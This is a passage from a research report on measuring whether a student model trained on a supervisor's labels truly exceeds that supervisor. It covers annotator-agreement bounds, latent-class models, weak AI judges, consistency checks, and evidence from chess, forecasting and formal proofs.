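At least two judges should decide some of the questions independently, to show whether the verdicts are repeatable. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), one judge classified models' answers without knowing which version came from the corrected text, and a second judgement agreed on 58 of 60. High agreement rules out careless judging, but two judges can still share a misconception.

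Beyond that, money is usually better spent on more questions than on more judges, for the same reason that Dorner and Hardt recommend one label per question. Extra questions are especially cheap here because they don't need reference answers. If the judges share a bias, neither more questions nor more judges will remove it.

Judges also need more choices than "student" and "supervisor", even though they don't know which is which:

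- The first answer is right.
- The second answer is right.
- Both are acceptable.
- Neither is right, or the question has no right answer.
- The available evidence can't settle it.

The third and fourth verdicts count as ties. If judges had to pick a winner on these questions, their choices would add noise at best, and at worst favor whichever system sounds more confident.

Unsettled questions are different, because one side may be right. If the ten "neither" verdicts in the example had been "can't settle it", the true lead could be anywhere from 3 points (if the supervisor was right on all ten) to 5 points (if the student was), before allowing for sampling error. Such questions can be common. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), 24 of 80 questions remained unresolved because neither of two models found a unique answer that the source supported. The researchers didn't count the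 answer keys for those questions as wrong.

A researcher who also wants to report each system's accuracy has to check some of the questions on which the systems agree. It's best to mix these with the disputed questions and pair each agreed answer with a plausible alternative, so that the judges can't tell which questions are disputed.

In the example, the two systems agree on 850 questions. If the judges check a random 100 of these and find eight wrong, then about 68 of the 850 are wrong. That puts the student's accuracy at about 87% and the supervisor's at about 83%, each with a margin of roughly 5 points. The lead between them is still known to within 2.3 points. If the researcher had assumed that every shared answer was right, the estimates would have been 94% and 90%.

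## Can superiority be shown when every judge is fallible?

A blind review of disagreements needs a judge who is usually right and favours neither side. These conditions are hard to check when the student may be better than every available judge. Several methods try to avoid the need for a trustworthy judge by studying how often fallible judges agree. They all rely on assumptions about whose mistakes overlap, which are likely to be false for a student that learned from its judges' labels.

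### Two bounds that need no correct answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator without knowing any correct answers. The method calculates the highest average accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the annotators' highest possible average, the model is more accurate.

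The bound on the annotators comes from how often they agree with one another:

1. Each question has one correct answer, so two annotators agree whenever both are right. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. Assume that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another annotator is right. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, it is at least 72%.
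3. Each annotator also agrees with themselves 100% of the time, which is at least their own accuracy squared.
4. Average over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves. The average of the products equals the square of the average accuracy, so the average agreement is at least that square.

average true accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

The assumption in step 2 is usually reasonable, because annotators tend to find the same questions easy. It could fail if they had complementary skills. Shared mistakes raise the annotators' agreement and therefore the bound, which only makes it harder for the model to pass.

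With few annotators, the self-pairs make the bound loose. If three annotators are each right on 80% of yes/no questions and make independent mistakes, any two agree 68% of the time, and the bound is 88.7%. With ten such annotators, it falls to 84.4%.

Leaving out the self-pairs gives a lower figure, 82.5%, which Xu, Walder and Xu call an empirical approximation because it isn't a guaranteed bound. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of questions. The square root of that is 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%. The lower figure is a valid bound if all the annotators are equally accurate, and with many annotators it hardly differs from the proven bound. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses questions with 100 human labels each, for which the squares of the two figures could differ by at most 0.01.

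The bound on the model comes from its measured accuracy, with the annotators' combined labels (usually a majority vote) as the reference answers:

1. Where the reference is right, the model matches it only by being right.
2. Where the reference is wrong, the model matches it only by repeating the mistake.
3. The model's true accuracy minus its measured accuracy is therefore the share of references that are wrong, multiplied by a difference. The difference is how often the model is right on those questions minus how often it repeats the mistake.
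4. Assume that the model is right on those questions at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Its true accuracy is then at least as high as its measured accuracy.

In an example from the paper's 2023 version, the reference is right on 70% of yes/no questions. The model is right on 80% of the questions the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Its true accuracy is 74%, but its accuracy measured against the reference is 68%. Xu, Walder and Xu call the assumption mild because even a random guesser satisfies it, picking the right answer as often as any particular wrong one.

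Both bounds are estimates from a finite test, so the researcher also needs a margin for chance. Let U be the annotators' bound, L the model's measured accuracy and N the number of questions. The researcher adds an allowance t to U² and subtracts an allowance v from L, choosing them so that L − v = √(U² + t). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its true value, then gives:

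confidence ≥ 1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Nv²)

### Results on two language tasks

Xu, Walder and Xu applied the method to models that are now old. On SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SST-2, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 10,000 | 1,821 |
| Human labels per question | 5 | 3 |
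| Best model's measured accuracy | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Proven bound on the average annotator | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| Approximate bound, without self-pairs | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Reported confidence, using the approximate bound | 0.9999 | 0.62 |
| Confidence from the same formula, using the proven bound | about 0.71 | none |

Both models passed the proven bound, but the reported confidences are for the approximate one. The approximate bound is fairly plausible here, because a changing group of people from a large pool supplied the labels, so the annotators in each position were probably about equally accurate. But it is still an extra assumption, and without it the confidence for SNLI drops from near certainty to about 0.71.

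However, Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible distribution. The models' margins over the proven bounds are more than four standard errors on SNLI and about two and a half on SST-2. The assumption about repeated mistakes is therefore a bigger reason to doubt the results than chance in the choice of questions.

To test their assumptions, Xu, Walder and Xu made two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour in each of 100 images of coloured shapes, and the most common shape in each of another 100. On the colour task, the average worker was right 83.6% of the time, rising to 85.0% when another worker was right. On the shape task, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. The first assumption therefore held in both tasks.

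The second held too. Where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the two models tested were always right about colour. On shape, the weaker model was right on 57.9% of these questions and the stronger on 89.5%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 19 such questions. More importantly, the models had learned to detect shapes from computer-generated images, not from the workers' labels, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes.

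### When the student learned from its judges

A student trained on similar annotators' labels can learn the reference's mistakes. In the example with a reference that is right on 70% of questions, suppose the student has learned many of those mistakes, so it is right on 40% of the questions the reference gets wrong instead of 60%. Its true accuracy falls to 68%, while its measured accuracy rises to 74%. The measured accuracy, which was supposed to be a lower bound, is now six points above the true accuracy.

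This can make a student appear better than the average annotator when it is worse. Suppose five people label 1,000 film reviews. All five are right on the 800 ordinary reviews, but only two of them recognise sarcasm, so the majority vote is wrong on all 200 sarcastic reviews. The average annotator is right on 88%, and the proven bound is 95.1%. A student trained on majority votes like these misreads all the sarcastic reviews and makes 30 other mistakes. It matches 97% of the votes, which is above the bound, but its true accuracy is 77%. More reviews of the same kind would raise the calculated confidence towards 1.

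Real students do copy mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors consistently often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. That is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. On yes/no questions, the exact share that both get wrong is:

both wrong = (1 + agreement − student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / 2

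In the example from the start of the report, the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student on 74%, and they agree on 90%. Both are wrong on 23%, so the student repeats 230 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes per thousand questions. The student is more accurate than its supervisor, but a test marked with the supervisor's labels would put the student's accuracy at 90%.

On yes/no questions marked this way, the lower bound holds only if the student repeats no more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, that is, if it agrees with the supervisor no more often than it answers correctly. Burns and colleagues saw agreement fall below the student's accuracy in only a few settings, where they had reinforced the student's own confident answers. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, but the supervisors were small models, not people.

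Even without knowing the correct answers, researchers can measure how often a student agrees with its supervisor, and this limits how much more accurate the student can be. A student that agrees with its supervisor on 97% of questions can be at most 3 percentage points more accurate. Low agreement leaves room for a larger lead but doesn't show that one exists, because the student may be wrong where the two disagree.

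The method of Xu, Walder and Xu is more convincing if the reference labels come from people unlike those who labelled the training data. They also recommend checking the assumptions on a few questions with known correct answers. The important check is whether the student answers correctly or repeats the mistake on questions the reference gets wrong. If the reference is wrong on 10% of questions, a researcher needs to know the correct answers to about 300 questions to find 30 such cases.

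Even a sound result says only that the student beats the average annotator, not the panel whose majority vote marks the test.

### Estimating every judge's accuracy from their agreement

Latent-class models try to estimate the accuracy of each judge separately. The "latent class" is the correct answer, which nobody observes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a model for patient records, where the observers' answers contain errors and the patient's true answer is unknown. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

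1. Start with a guess at each correct answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A simple case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges answer yes/no questions, make independent mistakes, and are as accurate on "yes" questions as on "no" questions. Define a judge's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing has a skill of 0 and perfection a skill of 1. For any two judges:

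2 × agreement − 1 = first judge's skill × second judge's skill

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to solve for each judge's accuracy. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the judges' accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming they do better than guessing.

The calculation goes badly wrong when two of the judges share mistakes. Take the student and supervisor that agree on 90% of questions, and add an outside judge who is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes. The outside judge agrees with the student on 64.4% of questions and with the supervisor on 62%. The equations then give:

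| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 74% | 99% |
| Supervisor | 70% | 91% |
| Outside judge | 80% | 65% |

The method treats the student's agreement with its supervisor as evidence that both are accurate, so the outside judge, which is the best of the three, appears to be the worst. The method still ranks the student above the supervisor, because the outside judge favours neither. But the researcher could have found that ranking just by checking which of the two agrees with the outside judge more often.

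Hui and Walter proposed a version in 1980 that needs only two judges but two groups of cases. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions: the disease is more common in one group than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the two tests make independent errors. Each group gives three independent numbers (the shares of the four combinations of two results, less one because they add up to 100%), so the data give six in total, exactly as many as there are unknowns. The unknowns are how often each test detects the disease, how often each clears a healthy animal, and how common the disease is in each group.

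For the student and supervisor, the two groups could be film reviews, with 70% positive in one group and 30% in the other. If the student copies mistakes as before, this method also estimates the student's accuracy at 99% and the supervisor's at 91%. These wrong estimates fit the observed counts perfectly, so the researcher could not detect the error from the data.

A model can allow for errors that judges share, but this adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the data may then no longer determine a unique answer. With more judges, the approach can work. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people taking five tests, four of which could share errors. Models that wrongly assumed independent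 errors gave biased estimates, and their 95% intervals missed the true values too often. Allowing for shared errors reduced precision only slightly, so Keddie and colleagues recommend it even when researchers are unsure whether such errors exist.

In those simulations, the researchers knew which tests were alike and which one was independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* stresses that an analyst needs this knowledge, ideally from understanding how the tests work. For a student model, the training history provides part of this knowledge. The analysis should treat the student, its supervisor and any judge similar to the supervisor as related, and it also needs several unrelated judges.

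Adding AI judges may not add independent judgments. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four models to find the step at which AI agents had gone wrong. The two judges from the GPT-6 family agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3, and tended to place the mistake earlier. The paper concludes that the four judges behaved as two families with different biases, and that agreement within a family overstates how reliable the judges are.

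### What a judge weaker than the student can contribute

Another option is to use a weak judge for most answers and a few correct labels to remove its bias. Without the correct labels, the judge can rank the models in reverse order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes/no questions when every model tested is right wherever the judge is right. A better model then disagrees with the judge more often. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a model with 85% true accuracy scores 95% against the judge's answers, and a model with 90% true accuracy scores 90%.

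High agreement with the correct marks doesn't rule out a large bias. A judge whose marks are right 85% of the time could overstate one model's accuracy by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so without further assumptions it could reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart. In one test, Llama-3 70B answered 79% of MMLU correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models.

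Prediction-powered inference removes the judge's bias from the estimate. Suppose the judge marks 90% of a student's 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check another 200 answers and find that 85% are correct, while the judge marks 91% of them as correct. The judge overestimated accuracy by six points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the student is 84%. If the judge is unreliable, researchers can also give it less weight so that the estimate is no less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

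However, the correction itself depends on the small number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the saving in correct labels is at most:

saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks. If the judge's marks are right no more often than the student's answers (but at least half the time), ρ² is at most one half and the saving factor is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of correct labels needed. For example, if the student is right on 90% of questions and the judge marks 90% of both right and wrong answers correctly, the factor is about 1.6, and the researcher would need about 610 correct labels to match the precision of 1,000.

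The limit applies to unbiased estimates from randomly chosen questions. In experiments on MMLU with yes/no marks, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's degree of confidence instead increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two when the student was better than the judge. The limit also applies to crowd workers whose majority vote is less accurate than the student.

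A judge can help much more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the student can reduce the number of correct labels needed by up to a factor of 2/ε. A judge with a quarter of the student's error rate could therefore reduce that number by up to a factor of eight.

Comparing two systems adds another difficulty. A common correction uses a small set of correct labels to measure how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses these two rates to adjust the standard a model must meet. The corrected accuracy is:

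(share of answers the judge accepts − acceptance rate for wrong answers) / (acceptance rate for right answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same two rates for both systems introduces bias if the judge treats their answers differently. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either system, but 20% of the student's wrong answers and 30% of the supervisor's, because it makes some of the same mistakes as the supervisor. If the student is right on 74% of questions and the supervisor on 70%, the judge accepts 71.8% of the student's answers and 72.0% of the supervisor's. Correcting both with the student's rates gives 74.0% and 74.3%, which wrongly puts the supervisor ahead. The researcher needs to measure the judge's error rates separately on each system's answers.

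*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. This should help when the judge is good at ordinary reviews and bad at sarcastic ones, but only if the researcher knows to separate them.

Some biases are easier to measure because the researcher can change their cause. For example, showing a judge the same two answers in both orders reveals a preference for the first or second position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, in a task to find the best of many candidates, correcting this preference in a Llama judge raised the share of top candidates found from 50% to 61%. Choosing the comparisons more carefully as well raised it to 82%. But changing the order won't reveal that a judge misreads sarcasm in the same way as the supervisor.

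### Finding errors through contradictions

Some errors can be detected without a judge because the system contradicts itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask related questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, although the check can't show which.

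Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluation of a position runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board can't change the outcome. Doing so still changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures in their checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They found up to nine times as many serious contradictions with a search designed to find them as with random sampling.

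These errors don't show that Leela is worse than people at chess. A student can therefore contradict itself and still be better than its supervisor.

Consistency can't prove superiority either. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance is useless, yet it passes several of the checks Fluri and colleagues used. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, rephrasing a question never changes its answer, and its forecasts satisfy Bayes' rule. More generally, Fluri and colleagues point out that finding no errors does not mean there are none.

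An AI judge can also be highly consistent but unreliable. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge marked 2,160 customer-service episodes twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Yet it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 49% to 68% of episodes, depending on the model and task. On the remaining 32% to 51%, at least one of the two must have been wrong.

Training a model to pass one check may not improve its overall consistency. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between its answers to differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a good reason to keep some checks out of training.

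A supervisor's contradictions limit how accurate it can be. Suppose a researcher rewords each of 1,000 film reviews without changing its meaning, and the supervisor gives different verdicts on the two versions of 400 of them. Exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 400 of the supervisor's 2,000 verdicts are wrong and its accuracy on these texts is at most 80%. A judge only has to check that the rewording kept the meaning, not decide which verdicts are right. To show that the student is better, the researcher still needs evidence that the student's accuracy is above 80%, and the student's consistency can't provide it.

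## What evidence does not depend on the supervisor's judgement?

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the answers. The rules of chess determine who won a game, a computer can check a formal proof, a storm's path shows whose forecast was closer, and some questions have answers recorded in advance. If a student beats its supervisor on such a task, the supervisor's mistakes can't have affected the marking. The researcher still needs enough games or questions and a fair test of the supervisor.

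### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to play chess by imitating people. They trained each model only on games from the chess website Lichess by players rated no higher than a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

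The chess players are the supervisors here, and their moves are the labels. The model trained on moves by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% of the points, counting a draw as half.

Zhang and colleagues measured the ratings in three steps:

1. They rated the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. It played several hundred games on Lichess against Maia bots, which are programs that imitate human players of particular strengths. The three settings came out at 1552, 1842 and 2142, with reported errors of 45 to 59 points.
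2. Each of their own models played 100 games against each setting. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.
3. They calculated the model's rating from the 300 results with Glicko-2, the system that Lichess uses.

A rating of 1450 based on 300 such games has a standard error of about 30 points. If the reported error of 45 points for the weakest Stockfish setting is also one standard error, the combined error is about 55 points and the 95% margin is roughly 110, so chance can't explain a lead of 450.

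A bigger worry is that no person played the models. Their ratings are based on games against Stockfish, whose own ratings come from games against Maia. A weakened chess program may also make strange mistakes that help some opponents more than others. This could easily shift a rating by 50 or 100 points, but probably not by 450.

### Why lowering the temperature helps

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next move, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. At temperature T, it picks a move with a probability proportional to p<sup>1/T</sup>, where p is the original probability. Suppose that 40% of the players in some position find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among three blunders. A model that has learned these proportions then plays as follows:

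| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At temperature 1, the model plays like a randomly chosen member of the group, including the blunders. At temperatures near zero, it always plays the group's most popular move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't be better than its best supervisor, assuming all supervisors contribute equally in every position. In their experiments, too, the models exceeded the rating limit only at low temperatures.

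Much of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 limit, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Shared mistakes are still a problem. If half of the players fall into one trap and only 30% find the best move, a low-temperature model falls into the trap every time. This may be why the model with the 1500 limit failed to exceed its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with random blunders added, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They also found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher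 limits.

That explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position occurs only once. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached around 1500. Perhaps a model of this size, playing without seeing the board, can't get much stronger whatever games it learns from.

The games show that the first model plays much better than the individual players it imitated, at least against programs, but not that it plays better than those players would as a team. A group of players rated 1000 who voted on every move might do just as well, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They also stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

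### Can a student know something that none of its supervisors knew?

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied two ways besides voting that a model can exceed the members of a group it learns from. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. Simulated experts, each with some correct knowledge, wrote the training texts. In the first two experiments, the experts also had false beliefs. The researchers knew every correct answer because they had built the network.

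- **Denoising** is the voting effect seen in chess. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
- **Selection** means relying on whichever expert knows the subject. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model was almost perfect, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.
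- **Generalization** means combining facts that no single expert had. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who founded that town. The model correctly named the founder of the person's birthplace, or answered a similar question, 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it exceeded 60%.

Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer every question in their own field correctly and half of the questions in the other's, so each scores 75% on a test split evenly between the two fields. If they wrote equal amounts about both fields, a model imitating both would also score 75%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own field, the model would score 90%.

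A group of supervisors could get the first two benefits without a student, by voting or by sending each question to the right specialist. Generalization is closer to the claim that a student can give answers its supervisors could not have given, and it was the hardest of the three to achieve. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Facts that somebody recorded in advance

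A question can be hard for people even though its answer is on record. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the posts. Five experienced readers were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

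The model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, didn't learn from these readers. It labelled the training examples itself, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM):

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions. For instance, post A can't be more likely than post B to be the man's while B is also more likely than A.
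4. Keep the change if the labels now fit together better, meaning that the model can more easily predict each one from the others. Otherwise, usually discard it.
5. Repeat, then use the finished labels as examples for the model.

With these labels, the model scored 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% it reached with correct labels. It did worse with labels from the human readers. With only 100 pairs, the readers' true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%, but the model is clearly more accurate.

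Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found much less benefit from ICM. The model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper, and about 78% with correct labels. That left only about three points for any method to gain, and feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples was enough to gain them. When they ran the official ICM code, label accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same.

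The criticism undermines the claim that ICM brought out the ability, but it hardly affects the comparison with people, because even the model without examples was about 15 points ahead of the readers. But the readers had no chance to practise with feedback, which might have improved their scores. Llama may also have seen some of the posts in pretraining, along with information about their authors. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to its training text.

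Another result in the same paper looks similar but is weaker evidence. When choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot reply, the model scored 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with human ones. The reference answers were majority votes of four annotators, so the higher score shows closer agreement with the majority, which may be wrong.

### Forecasts

Answers to questions about the future can't leak into the training data, because nobody knows them yet. Researchers often grade forecasts of yes/no events with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

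A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the student forecasts 60% while the supervisor forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the supervisor has the lower squared error, 0.04 against 0.16. The student therefore does worse 60% of the time, even though its forecast is exactly right and its average squared error is lower, at 0.24 against 0.28. A researcher would need about 190 independent events of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

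Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are a good example of this type of evidence. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September of the 2026 season the company's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. The model's forecasts were public before anyone knew the outcome, the errors are measured in nautical miles, and the professionals it was compared with had every tool available. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) states that the model can give an extra day of warning.

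The 30% figure may be somewhat inflated because it is the largest of several for different forecast lengths. Forecasts for the same storm also aren't independent. But the model beat the official forecasts for the second season in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. The comparison is therefore with forecasters who could consult the model, and it doesn't show how much better the model would be than people working without it.

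This model learned from records of past weather and storms, not from the center's forecasters, so it isn't a student in this report's sense. Its success shows that AI can beat experts at their own task, but not that a model can exceed the experts whose judgements trained it. To test whether a model can do that, researchers could train one on the forecasters' predictions and give it the same test.

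### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If Lean accepts a student model's proof, the formal statement is proved, even if no human supervisor can follow the argument. A proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, whereas lucky guesses inflate the score on a multiple-choice test.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the one they intended. A person has to check that the statement is right, which is usually far easier than judging the proof.

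A checked proof also doesn't measure the supervisor's ability. To show that the student is better at finding proofs, a researcher has to give both the same problems and a comparable amount of time. If the student practised with the checker, the checker was also one of its supervisors, so the student's success doesn't show what the original supervisor's labels alone can achieve.

Tests of computer code work in a similar way but provide weaker evidence, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. The audits of coding benchmarks also found that tests sometimes reject correct programs.

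### Does the student's lead survive new conditions?

A student's lead over its supervisor may disappear when conditions change, even if no judge could have distorted the measurement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. They trained the student on those labels and tested it on images with the same kind of corruption. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, but more accurate when both the labelling and the test used ordinary photographs.

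The correct labels came from the original photographs, so they didn't depend on anyone recognizing the corrupted versions. Researchers can use the same method elsewhere by starting with a question whose answer they know and removing information until people find it hard to answer.

In this experiment, the unfamiliar images affected the labels themselves. A comparable human case would be a radiologist labelling scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon and colleagues got better results by training several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with examples on which all the supervisors agreed.

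Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied a different change. Their students learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using a supervisor's labels on one dataset, and then took tests on other datasets. Their accuracies give these results for students trained in the ordinary way:

| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 12 | 24 |
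| Student ahead of supervisor | 9 | 22 |
| Average lead | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

Despite the paper's title, the students' lead was larger on average on the unfamiliar datasets, but its size was hard to predict. One student led by 3.1 points on its own dataset but tied on another. Another student trailed by 3.1 points on its own dataset and roughly tied elsewhere.

A student can also keep its lead over its supervisor when both score barely above chance. One student scored 75.7% on its own dataset and its supervisor 74.0%. On another dataset, they scored 54.4% and 53.0%, where guessing would score 50%. On new datasets, the students were on average 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. A model trained on correct labels from the old dataset was still about 5.2 points below, so the supervisor's labels weren't the main reason for such drops.

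People or AI judges supplied the preferences in these datasets, so this study tests new conditions without removing the dependence on judgement.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

People would most like to rely on a better student for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a long research plan has a subtle flaw. Results on games, proofs and forecasts are only indirect evidence about such questions, because we must also assume that whatever makes the student better on those tasks works on these questions too.

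The best argument that a student's lead on checkable tasks extends to uncheckable ones is that the same model, with the same training, does both. If a student beats its supervisor on many different tasks, and keeps its lead as the questions get harder for the supervisor, it would be odd for the lead to vanish exactly where people can no longer check the answers. Suppose the lead averages 3 points across checkable tasks, with a standard deviation of 4 points between tasks. If the lead varies roughly normally, the student should be ahead on about 77% of further tasks of the same kind.

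There is also some evidence that a model's internal representation of truth can carry over from easy tasks to very different ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. With Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was only 0.67.

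The best argument against inferring a model's ability on uncheckable tasks from its results on checkable ones is that the two kinds of task differ. AI companies can train models most heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, so a model may be unusually good at the tasks used to test it. A method's success can fail to carry over even between two checkable tasks. One method from Anthropic's automated-researcher study helped on mathematics but made the student model worse at coding.

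Canavan and colleagues argue that standard tests make methods that need no labels, or only labels for easy tasks, look too good. In most such tests, nothing is more noticeable to the model than whether an answer is true. They built datasets where something else is:

- They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.
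- They asked whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

These failures were visible only because the correct answers were available. On a task without them, a method could label statements by political leaning and nobody would know. The experiments didn't include fine-tuned students or weak-to-strong methods, so a student trained on a supervisor's labels might do better. But those labels could also make the problem worse if the supervisor is politically biased.

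The inference seems reasonable for tasks that closely resemble checkable ones, and weak for tasks on which people share a strong but mistaken belief. Researchers can test it by treating a checkable task as if it were uncheckable, and looking at the correct answers only after choosing the method and recording both systems' answers. The test is most informative if the task includes a popular misconception, because a student that has only learned what people believe will fail it.
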